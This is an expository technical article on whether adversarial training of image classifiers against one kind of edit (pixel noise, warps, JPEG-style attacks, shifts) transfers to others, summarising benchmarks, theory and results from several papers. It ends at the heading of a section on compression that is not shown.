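# Does robustness to one kind of edit carry over to others? Insertions, deletions and compression as tests

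## Kinds of edit, and what counts as transfer between them

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not affect that answer. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone brightens it, crops it or saves it as a smaller file. A film review has the same verdict when "movie" replaces "film", and a malicious program is still malicious after its author pads it with useless bytes. These changes are edits, which the technical literature mostly calls perturbations. Models often fail on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a change too small for a person to see can make an otherwise accurate image classifier give the wrong answer.

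The usual remedy is to train the model on edited inputs. Somebody then has to decide which edits, and nothing obliges an attacker, or a website that recompresses every upload, to keep to that decision. Hence the practical question of whether training against one kind of edit helps against another. A gain of that sort goes by the name of transfer. (Security researchers also speak of a "transfer attack" when one attack works on several models, which is a different matter.)

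### Edit families and adversarial training

An edit family is the set of changes that one kind of operation can produce. S(x) denotes all the versions of an input x that the family allows, including x itself. In image research, the most common choice is the L∞ family, which allows every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε, for example 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 family limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. For text, S(x) might contain every sentence that results from replacing at most three words with synonyms.

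Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to make the current model fail, with the alterations confined to S(x). As a formula, it looks for the model parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here y is the right answer for x, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum selects the most damaging edit the family allows. The expectation averages that damage over the data, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that average. Mądry and colleagues search for the most damaging edit with projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random point in S(x), computes which small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, and returns to the nearest allowed image if the step has left the set. After several rounds, the training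 procedure updates the model on the resulting image.

An edit can be written as a quantity added to x, which suits images of fixed size. Deleting a word from a sentence can't be written this way, so a general set S(x) is more useful for comparing kinds of edit. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines this set as a neighbourhood of x.

If training succeeds and the loss is small everywhere in S(x), no edit in that set can fool the model, but edits outside it still might. The literature can obscure this limit because it uses "attack" to mean either a way of searching a set of edits or the set itself. Mądry and colleagues use the first meaning when they conjecture that a model robust to their search will resist every other attack that relies on gradients. Their conjecture doesn't cover other sets of edits. A search can also miss the edit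 with the highest loss, so a good score against it is evidence of robustness, not proof. A certificate is stronger because it mathematically guarantees that no edit within a stated set and size changes the answer, but it doesn't cover edits outside that set either.

Suppose a model trains against S and is then tested on edits from another family, T. Even if the photographs are of the same kind as before, this is a distribution shift, a mismatch between training and test conditions, in the edits rather than the data. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the two kinds of shift, with 23 in the input data and 6 in the edits, which it calls "threat models". *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* makes the same analogy and treats each type of attack as a separate domain, starting from the observation that robustness to one type often fails to carry over to others.

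Dai and colleagues put the separation into one line. Write L_T(f) for the expected worst-case loss of model f under family T, L_S(f) for the same under S, and L̂_S(f) for the loss under S on the training examples, the only one of the three that a developer can compute. Then

$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \big[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the added error from meeting edits in T instead of S, and the second is the ordinary gap between training examples and fresh ones. They prove that the first is at most a constant times what they call variation, which is the distance in the model's internal features between the two versions of an input within T that lie furthest apart, averaged over the data. A model whose features barely move under T will therefore do nearly as well on T as on S. But the developer does not know T and can measure variation only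 on S, so the argument needs an assumption that small variation under S implies fairly small variation under T. That may be reasonable when T is a looser version of S. When S is pixel noise and T is cropping, whether the assumption holds is close to the question one wanted to answer.

Their formal definition of an unforeseen adversary is also narrower than common usage. It requires T to contain all of S and more, so T is always at least as hard as S. Most experiments on unseen edit types (families not used in training) do not meet this requirement. The set of insertions does not contain the set of substitutions, for example, and an unseen family can be easier than the one used in training.

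### Changed values, shifted positions

Pixel noise, word substitution and overwriting bytes in a program all change values. The input keeps its length, and whatever the edit did not touch stays where it was. The natural measure is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. (Images use the L∞ or L2 size instead, since a pixel can change by a little or a lot.)

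Insertions and deletions shift everything after them. Deleting the first letter of ABCDEFGH leaves BCDEFGH, and all eight positions have changed, including the last, which is now empty. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, counts this deletion as 1. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Adding an X at the end to restore the length gives BCDEFGHX, whose Hamming distance from ABCDEFGH is 8, the largest possible, while the edit distance is 2.

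This is why *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a study of classifiers for sequences such as program files, rejects the measures used in image research. Those measures cover only sequences of the same length, and even then they leave out sequences that are slightly misaligned. Edit distance avoids both problems. Any r substitutions also lie within edit distance r, so a model that withstands all edits up to that distance withstands r substitutions, but a model that withstands r substitutions may not withstand insertions and deletions within the same distance.

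Substitutions and insertions differ in how they change the input as the model processes it, which depends on how the model reads. The number of possible edits does not explain the difference, since an eight-letter string over a 26-letter alphabet has 200 neighbours at one substitution and 226 at one insertion. A shift in position barely affects a classifier that only counts which words occur, but a classifier that reads a particular field at byte 60 of a file will miss it if a byte is inserted at the front. Similarly, cropping an image and enlarging the rest to the original size moves nearly every surviving detail to a new place.

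The search described above is also hard to apply to insertions and deletions. It can change pixel values in small steps that follow the gradient, but a word is either inserted or not. Searches over text or program files therefore have to try whole candidates or use a continuous substitute for them.

### Compression, with JPEG as the example

Compression with loss behaves differently again. A codec, the program that compresses and restores a file, keeps length and position roughly intact, but it sends many different inputs to the same output, and what it throws away depends on the content. JPEG shows how. The specification from CCITT (1992), then the international committee for telephone and telegraph standards, describes the lossy process in these steps:

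1. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, starting at the top left corner. For ordinary 8-bit images it subtracts 128 from every value, so that mid-grey becomes zero.
2. A discrete cosine transform turns the 64 values in each block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern. The first stands for the block's average brightness and the others for ripples of increasing fineness.
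3. The encoder divides each coefficient by its own step size, which it takes from a table of 64 numbers.
4. It rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. To restore the picture, the decoder multiplies each number by the same step size and reverses the transform.

Apart from small arithmetic errors, the damage happens in step 4. With coefficient c and step size q, the decoder gets back

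$$q \times \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

CCITT prescribes no default step sizes. A brightness table in *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard* starts with a step size of 16, and its first row ends at 61 for the highest horizontal frequency.

With a step of 16, a coefficient of 7 is lost because 7 divided by 16 is about 0.44, which rounds to 0. A coefficient of 70 gives 4.375, which rounds to 4 and is restored as 4 times 16, or 64, so the stronger signal survives with a modest error. The coefficient in the first position equals eight times the block's average distance from mid-grey, so a value of 7 there corresponds to a brightness difference of less than one grey level. For a ripple with a step of 61, any coefficient up to 30 is lost.

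Compression maps many inputs to one in the sense that every coefficient between 56 and 72 becomes 64. Its effect also depends on the image's content. Suppose someone hides a signal by adding 7 to a coefficient. If the coefficient was 0, compression removes the addition. If it was 64, the sum of 71 becomes 64, so the addition is lost again. But if it was 70, the sum of 77 becomes 80, while the unaltered coefficient would have become 64, so the addition of 7 produces a difference of 16. Adding a fixed amount of noise to every image would not reproduce this dependence on the original coefficient.

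At a fixed quality setting, each image has only one compressed version, so an attacker has nothing to search. The worst case is either that version or the original, unless the attacker combines compression with other edits. Compression is also hard to train through because rounding is flat almost everywhere. Moving a coefficient from 7.0 to 7.1 leaves the output unchanged, so a gradient that passes through the rounding step carries no information. Developers who want a codec inside a trainable system need a smooth approximation of it, or a design in which no gradient has to pass through it.

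The arithmetic of compression gives some reason to believe the common claim that it is the hard case for robustness, at least for systems that depend on faint signals. Watermarking is the main example, since one network hides a message in an image and another has to read it back. For a classifier that recognizes a dog by its outline, losing faint signals may do little harm, and it might even help if an attacker added them. The claim therefore needs testing in each setting, and the cases below provide those tests.

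### Measuring transfer

The most informative design is a grid with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers against five types of attack (L∞, L2, L1, elastic warping and a JPEG attack), each at six or seven sizes, and then tested every model against every attack at every size. The cells where the two types match show how well training protects against the type of attack it used, and the other cells show whether that protection transfers to other types.

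Their JPEG attack searches for a harmful change among images whose JPEG coefficients lie within ε of the original's. It therefore tests a worst-case change to those coefficients, not JPEG compression itself. A model could withstand the attack and still do poorly on ordinary compressed files, or the reverse.

Measuring transfer from a grid also requires a model with no adversarial training. Suppose such a model classifies 20% of texts correctly when an attacker may insert words. After training against substitutions, it classifies 80% correctly under substitution and 35% under insertion. Transfer is the rise from 20% to 35%. The drop from 80% to 35% shows how much weaker the protection is outside the training family. Papers that report only this drop can make useful training look worthless. A decent score on an unseen edit type is also little evidence of transfer if the model scored the same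 before adversarial training.

Edits also differ in severity, meaning how much they change the input. An L∞ limit of 8 is not comparable to an elastic limit of 8. Kang and colleagues propose two rules for choosing comparable ranges. At the smallest size, a model trained against the attack should do about as well as an ordinary model does on clean images. At the largest, the attack should cut accuracy substantially even after such training, or distort images enough to confuse people. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a second paper by the same group (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), shows that testing a narrow range can be misleading. A model trained against L2 changes seems to defend well against small elastic warps, and only larger warps reveal that the robustness has not transferred.

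That second paper also turns severity matching into a score. For a test attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆,

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k} \text{accuracy of the model against } A \text{ at size } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k} \text{best accuracy from training directly against } A \text{, tested at } \varepsilon_k}$$

A score of 50 means that the model keeps half the accuracy that direct training would have achieved. The denominator makes strong and weak attacks roughly comparable because it reflects how hard each one is for a model trained against it. Computing the denominator requires training many models against A. If adversarial training works poorly against some family of attacks, the denominator is low, and a poor model can still get a high score there.

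Measuring the change in the input directly takes less work. For images, the usual measure is peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the edited image with the original pixel by pixel and is given in decibels; a lower figure means a larger change. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) argue for reporting it beside every result because an edit's nominal settings are a misleading guide to how much it changes the image. For example, raising a blur parameter from 1.0 to 2.5 lowers the ratio only from 30.13 to 28.98 decibels when the filter is 3 pixels wide, but from 28.64 to 24.27 when it is 9 pixels wide.

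However, decibels are a poor measure of shifts in position, which matter most here. In the same study, halving an image's brightness and cropping it to half its area scored almost the same, at 12.24 and 12.22 decibels. But a watermark reader that looks for each hidden bit at a fixed place misread 0.01% of the bits after the brightness change and 49% after the crop, where guessing gives 50%. Matching edits on severity is still worth doing because it rules out the explanation that one edit was simply bigger, but it does not make the edits equally hard to withstand.

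The remaining problem is which edits to call unseen. Bistroń and Piotrowski criticise sorting test edits into only seen and held out, since a system trained on blur and tested on blur of a different width can still count as generalising. They use three labels: never trained on, trained on within this range, and trained on outside this range. Suppose an image classifier has trained on blur up to width 1 and on JPEG at quality 75 and above.

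| Test | Accuracy | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, width 0.8 | 95% | seen | trained on, within range |
| Blur, width 1.5 | 88% | held out | trained on, outside range |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 82% | held out | trained on, outside range |
| Crop to half the area | 25% | held out | never trained on |

With two labels, the classifier averages 65% on held-out edits, which could suggest decent generalisation. With three labels, its only result on an edit type absent from its training is 25%, on crops. If a classifier without this training also scores 25% on crops, the training has not transferred to them.

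Results for edits stronger than those used in training should also have their own column, because they measure robustness to a stronger edit rather than to a different kind of edit. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another at a given strength of shift may not hold under even a slightly stronger shift of the same type.

Deciding where a family of edits ends takes some judgement. JPEG and the video codec H.264 both cut the picture into blocks, transform them and round the coefficients, though H.264 also predicts blocks from their neighbours and from other frames. If a model was trained on JPEG but not on H.264, H.264 should be labelled "never trained on". But success on H.264 would be much weaker evidence of broad robustness than success on a crop.

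## Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes

Image classifiers are a good place to start because gradients can guide the search for a harmful edit, even when the edit is a warp or artificial snow. Experimenters can therefore train and test on the worst case from many families of edits. Training against pixel noise helps against other edits, sometimes a good deal, but much less than training against those edits directly. The benefit also varies a lot across families not seen in training.

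### Thirty-two attacks on one network

Kang and colleagues used one architecture for their whole grid, ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers. They trained it on 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their 32 attacks consist of six sizes of L∞ change, six of L2, seven of L1 (which limits the sum of all the pixel changes), six of the JPEG attack and seven of elastic warping. Each attack tries to make the model choose a particular wrong class, picked at random. During training, the size of the change varies at random between zero and a maximum. The search for a successful change takes 10 steps in training and 50 in testing, except for warps, which get 30 and 100 because they are harder to optimise. The group was not confident that even this many steps found the worst warps.

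An elastic warp gives each pixel the value found a short distance away in the original image. A smoothing filter makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the picture bends like a rubber sheet. This is the only one of the five families that moves content, so it is the most similar to insertion and deletion.

The JPEG attack differs from ordinary compression in that it searches for the most harmful change to an image's coefficients. In the group's later benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over six sizes of this attack, is only about 1%, the same as guessing among 100 classes. Without an attack, the same network classifies 94% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, even though they are themselves JPEG files.

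Training on warps transferred poorly to other attacks, and the resulting models did better against warps than against anything else. Once the training warps reached size 4 or more, accuracy generally rose against warps of the same size and fell against every other attack. Training against one family of attacks can therefore reduce robustness to others.

L2 training did somewhat better than the more common L∞ training. Kang and colleagues matched five perturbation sizes for L2 training with five for L∞ training. The L2 models were slightly less accurate against L∞ attacks and more accurate against all the others. Against the stronger half of the attacks, a single L2 model, trained at the largest size, did about as well as or better than L∞ training, even when the L∞ size was chosen to suit each attack.

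These conclusions depend on having tested many attack sizes, since transfer can look complete against a single mild warp and absent against a single severe one. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately dropping the small sizes of the L1, warp and JPEG attacks and the large sizes of L∞ and L2 from their grid. In the full grid, training on other families protects well against weak warps, but the trimmed grid suggests that it gives almost no protection against warps. The trimmed grid also wrongly suggests that L1 is the strongest pixel attack.

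Even with a full range of sizes, attacks are hard to compare, because doubling the size of a warp may not add as much difficulty as doubling the size of an L2 change. The group therefore drew only conclusions that hold however the sizes are matched. They could conclude that strong warp training does damage, because the damage appears against all the other attacks.

### Scores on unforeseen attacks

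The follow-up benchmark condenses such a grid into the UAR score, which gives a model's total accuracy over six sizes of an attack as a percentage of the best total that direct training achieves. For elastic warps, the best accuracies from direct training run from 85.9% at the smallest size to 22.5% at the largest and sum to 402, so a model whose accuracies sum to 201 scores 50. Kang and colleagues then average the scores for six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, and new attacks that add fog, snow or a patterned noise called Gabor noise. In the new attacks, as in the JPEG attack, the attacker optimises the pattern. Randomly drawn snow has little effect on a classifier, but lighter, optimised snow causes confident errors.

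| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Mean score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| L2, size 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

L2 training transfers to other attacks, raising the mean score from 14.0 for the undefended model to 50.7. It helps against every attack in the set except fog, even those that look nothing like L2 noise, such as warps, snow and Gabor noise. But the mean is still far below the best scores against each individual attack, which are all above 80 and often above 90.

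In the L∞ rows, going from size 4 to size 16 raises the score against L∞ from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowers the mean on unseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only against L∞ would therefore choose the model that does worse on average against unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues give a similar example in a short account for OpenAI. As L∞ training gets stronger, robustness to L1 first rises and then falls, while robustness to L∞ stays about level.

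The scores also make the poor result for warp training look less severe. Models trained on warps of size 2, 4 and 8 score 37, 36 and 31 against L∞ attacks, so stronger warp training does reduce robustness, as the grid indicated. But all three scores are at least four times the undefended model's 7.3, so training on warps still gives some robustness to pixel noise.

Adding a second attack to the training did little to broaden the protection. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation of L2 alone and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Training against L∞ and warps together scored 43 to 65 against warps, compared with 91 for training against warps alone. Some gains came without adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on clean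 images. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised the score only from 13.4 to 19.0.

In 2023 the group published a much larger version of the benchmark, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author. It covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and has nineteen attacks, eight of which form the core test. Four of the eight were in the older set (JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor). The others overlay wood-grain rings, shift colour channels in horizontal bars, scatter coloured polygons, or pixelate the image block by block. The new score, UA2, is the plain average of accuracy against the eight attacks, normally at one medium size each. It is simpler to compute than the old score, but it no longer corrects for how hard each attack is.

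An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 1.6% on this test, one trained on L∞ changes 10.0%, and one trained on L2 changes 13.9%. The group recommends L2 training as the baseline on the strength of these figures. The breakdown by attack supports a narrower reading:

| Attack | No adversarial training | L∞ training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
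| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Without the JPEG row, L∞ training averages 10.4% and L2 training 10.2%, so L2's overall lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. The likely reason is that the cosine transform preserves L2 length, so a limit on changes to the coefficients also limits the L2 size of the change in the pixels. But many small coefficient changes can add up to a large change at a single pixel, which L∞ training never includes. If this is right, the JPEG attack is effectively similar to an L2 attack, and success against it is weak evidence of broad robustness.

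A model can also score high on unseen attacks without transfer from adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network with no adversarial training, gets 0.0% against L∞ attacks but 19.2% on UA2, well above either adversarially trained ResNet-50. The best model in the benchmark is DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabelled images and scores 27.7%. A vision transformer with L∞ training comes close, at 25.8%, but resists very different attacks. The L∞-trained model classifies 52.6% of images correctly under the JPEG attack and 8.1% under the polygon attack, compared with 14.3% and 46.2% for DINOv2. The two approaches may therefore be worth combining. Combining L∞ training with PixMix, a data-augmentation method, worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. PixMix alone scored 15.0% and L∞ training alone 37.3%, but together they scored 45.1%.

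### Noise against small shifts

Training against one kind of edit can fail to help with another, or even do harm. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a simple statistical problem in which robustness to one kind of edit unavoidably conflicts with robustness to another.

The task is to guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature x₀ follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, where α is a constant. Each weak feature has mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d. A single weak feature predicts y only slightly better than chance, but the sum of all d predicts it well.

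If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02. On unedited inputs, a classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ is right 97.7% of the time, and so is one that uses the sign of the sum of the weak features. Their accuracy can differ once the input is edited.

In an L∞ attack, the attacker may change every feature by up to a fixed amount, here 2η, or 0.04. Moving each weak feature by 0.04 towards the wrong label changes its mean from +0.02 to −0.02, so the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, and the rule that adds them up is right only 2.3% of the time. The rule based on x₀ is still right about 97% of the time, because 0.04 is small next to a mean of 1. Resisting L∞ noise therefore means relying on the strong feature.

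The features can also be arranged in a grid, like pixels, that the attacker may rotate or shift slightly. Shuffling the weak features among themselves changes nothing because they all have the same distribution, so the attacker gains only by moving x₀. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, x₀ can end up in any of N = 49 positions. A classifier that uses the value at x₀'s usual position then gets a weak feature instead, and the attacker can choose a shift that puts one with the wrong sign there. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions and adds up the remaining features is safe from shifts but fails under L∞ noise.

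Tramèr and Boneh prove that no cleverer rule escapes this. For every classifier f,

$$\tfrac12\big[R_{\infty}(f) + R_{\text{shift}}(f)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

where R∞ and R_shift are its error rates under the two attacks. A classifier that always answers +1 has an average error of exactly one half, so nothing can do much better than that. The conflict is only nearly complete because a classifier could add up all N positions and keep a faint trace of x₀, which shrinks relative to the noise as 1/√N. For L∞ against L1 changes, they prove the bound without this remainder. An L1 attacker can spend the whole budget on x₀ and reverse it.

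The proof depends heavily on the data having one strong feature in one place. A photograph of a dog contains many strong signs of a dog, and most of them remain after a shift of three pixels. Tramèr and Boneh warn that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current models are so vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the weak features.

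Their experiments test separately whether robustness to one edit brings robustness to the other and whether one model can have both, two questions the theorem does not distinguish. On CIFAR-10, a network with no adversarial training classifies 0.0% of images correctly under L∞ noise and 5.9% under the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to three pixels. L∞ training raises accuracy to 71.0% under noise but only to about 9% under rotations and shifts. Training on rotations and shifts raises accuracy under them to about 83% but leaves it at 0.0% under noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gap after L∞ training is wider, with 91.4% accuracy under noise and about 0.2% under rotations and shifts.

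So there is almost no transfer in either direction, but one network can learn both kinds of robustness. When Tramèr and Boneh trained on whichever attack did more damage to each image, the CIFAR-10 model got 65.7% right against an attacker free to choose between the two. Without any conflict between the two kinds of robustness, it could have reached at most 71.0%. On MNIST the figures were 83.8% and 91.4%. For real images, the conflict lowers accuracy somewhat but is far from ruling out robustness to both. The main reason L∞ training fails against shifts must be that the training does nothing to encourage resistance to them.

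Even a model trained on both kinds of edit is vulnerable to a mix of them. An attacker can combine a rotation and shift with noise, applying each at a fraction of its full strength so that the fractions add up to one. This cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this difference from linear classifiers, where an attacker gains nothing by mixing two kinds of pixel noise instead of choosing the better one, but does gain by mixing noise with a shift.

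They also found a case where robustness only appeared to transfer. Their L∞-trained MNIST model seemed to resist gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, but attacks that used only the model's outputs broke it. Its true accuracy under L2 attack was 11.3%, against 8.5% for the undefended model. The model's first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below the L∞ limit. Most pixels in these digits are zero, so a small change to them has no effect on the output and the gradient there is zero. An L2 attack can succeed by pushing one pixel far past the threshold, but the zero gradient doesn't reveal this to a gradient-based search. A surprisingly good result on an unseen attack therefore needs checking with a gradient-free attack.

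### Attempts to widen the transfer

If the training family is too narrow, the obvious remedy is to broaden it. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained against an approximation of the set of all edits that a person would hardly notice. They compared images using LPIPS, the distance between the two images' activations in a neural network, normalised in each layer. Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training in which S(x) contains every image within a given LPIPS distance of x. The search raises the classifier's loss, with a penalty whenever the distance exceeds the limit.

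The measure also helps match the severity of different attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an image and its edited version for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They used about 14,000 answers to set sizes at which different attacks are about equally noticeable. LPIPS distance, computed with an older network, AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. The results below are for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at medium attack sizes. "Warp" is a spatial attack similar to the elastic one, "recolour" changes the image's colours, and the last column counts an image only if the model withstands all five attacks.

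| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG attack | Warp | Recolour | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Warp | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

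Perceptual training raises accuracy against all five attacks from 12.3% to 32.5%. It does better than L2 training against warps and recolouring, and slightly worse against L2 noise and the JPEG attack. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that average accuracy on unseen attacks rises from 31.5% with L2 training to 46.4% with perceptual training. That comparison overstates the gain. The L2 figure matches the table only if it includes the perceptual attack, against which the L2 model gets 0.5%, while the figure for perceptual training excludes that attack. Over the four attacks that neither model trained on (L∞, JPEG, warp and recolour), L2 training averages 39.2% and perceptual training 48.6%, a gain of 9 points instead of 15.

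Testing at a single size can understate how much protection training gives. In the row for warp training, the score against L∞ noise is only 2.6%, which suggests that training on warps gives almost no protection against it. Kang and colleagues average scores over six sizes, and their warp-trained models score more than four times as high as undefended ones. The two warps differ in detail, as do the attackers' goals, but much of the contrast probably comes from the smaller sizes, where partial protection still shows.

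This may not count as transfer, because nearly every image that an L2 or warp attack could spoil was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The training family therefore largely covers the test families, a point Dai and colleagues make about the method. Covering more edits in training is a good way to make a model robust to them, but the result is weaker evidence about edits not covered in training, such as a visible sticker. The model is also not fully robust to its own training family, since the strongest perceptual attack reduces its accuracy to 2.4%.

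The 2023 benchmark is a more independent check because its designers chose the attacks without reference to perceptual training. On a 100-class version, Kang and colleagues found that perceptual training scored 26.2%, against 22.6% for the best model trained on pixel changes. Perceptual training was still ahead, but by less than half the earlier margin.

Variation regularisation leaves the training family alone and changes what the model learns from it. Because a developer cannot measure how far the model's internal features move under an unseen family T, Dai and colleagues penalise their movement under S instead. Training minimises

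$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(f(x'),y_i)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second finds the two allowed versions of an image whose features h are furthest apart and penalizes the distance between them, with λ setting the weight. In the main experiments, h is the network's final list of class scores. A model could satisfy the first term by barely classifying every version correctly, but to keep the second term small it must also give them all similar scores.

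For a ResNet-18 trained on L2 changes to CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy against warps from 0.8% to 34.4%, the largest gain in the study, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With L∞ training, accuracy against warps rose from 4.4% to 18.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 10 points. The same model did not improve against larger L2 changes (24.9% before, 24.4% after). On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy against warps by only one point after L∞ training.

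All this assumes that features which change little under S will also change fairly little under T. Dai and colleagues checked this on 315 network snapshots for each of two training families, and the change under T never exceeded a modest multiple of the change under S. But in every check, T was a larger or additional pixel-noise family, where one would most expect the assumption to hold. They did not run the check for warps, and they concede that the bound can be too loose to predict losses well. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, states that when a defence withstands one attack, there is little understanding of which others it will withstand.

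Adding the penalty to perceptual training raised the score in the 2023 benchmark from 26.2% to 29.5%. In Dai and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy against the strongest perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% without lowering clean accuracy.

A later project treats unseen attacks as something a developer will eventually see. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, start with a model trained against one attack and fine-tune it briefly each time a new one turns up. Their penalty measures how far an edit can move the class scores away from those of the unedited image. Up to a sampling error D that shrinks as the number of examples n grows, they show that

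$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\; M\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\lVert f(x')-f(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in T(x_i)}\lVert f(x')-f(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

where f(x) is the list of class scores and M is a constant that depends on the loss. Unlike the 2022 result, this one does not need T to contain S, so it applies to warps and recolouring as they stand. The old difficulty remains in the second maximum, which nobody can compute or penalise before T is known.

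They tested models trained on one pixel-noise family against twelve attacks, including the eight core attacks of the 2023 benchmark. For L2 training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 48.9%. About 60% of that gain came from warps, where accuracy rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, and recolouring, where it rose from 33.7% to 51.0%. Accuracy rose from 15.0% to 22.5% under pixelation but only from 64.2% to 66.8% under the JPEG attack, and it fell slightly under Gabor noise and polygons. Against an attacker free to choose among all twelve, accuracy rose from 0.1% to only 5.9%.

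Surprisingly, a simpler penalty did at least as well on some measures. It penalizes changes in the model's scores under random noise instead of searching for the worst edit. After L∞ training, it raised accuracy against warps from 6.3% to 42.3% and against the JPEG attack from 54.0% to 60.1%, but lowered accuracy against L∞ itself from 51.0% to 40.6%. The penalty that searches for the worst edit kept accuracy on the original attack but left accuracy against the JPEG attack almost unchanged at 53.9%. A developer who cares more about unseen edits than the known one might reasonably prefer the random version.

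A model can easily lose robustness to an earlier attack when it is fine-tuned on a new one. A CIFAR-10 model trained on L2 changes had 69.7% accuracy against them, but 45.5% after fine-tuning on warps alone. Fine-tuning it next on L∞ changes cut its accuracy against warps from 54.5% to 11.2%. With the penalty in place throughout, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.2% against L2 changes and from 61.5% to 47.3% against warps.

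Replaying earlier attacks during fine-tuning helps as well. After fine-tuning on L2, warping, L∞ and recolouring attacks in turn, a model with both replay and the penalty classified 34.9% of images correctly against the worst of the four, compared with 29.4% for replay alone. Training from scratch on all four reached 37.4% but took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

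## Image recognition and fake-image detection after ordinary compression

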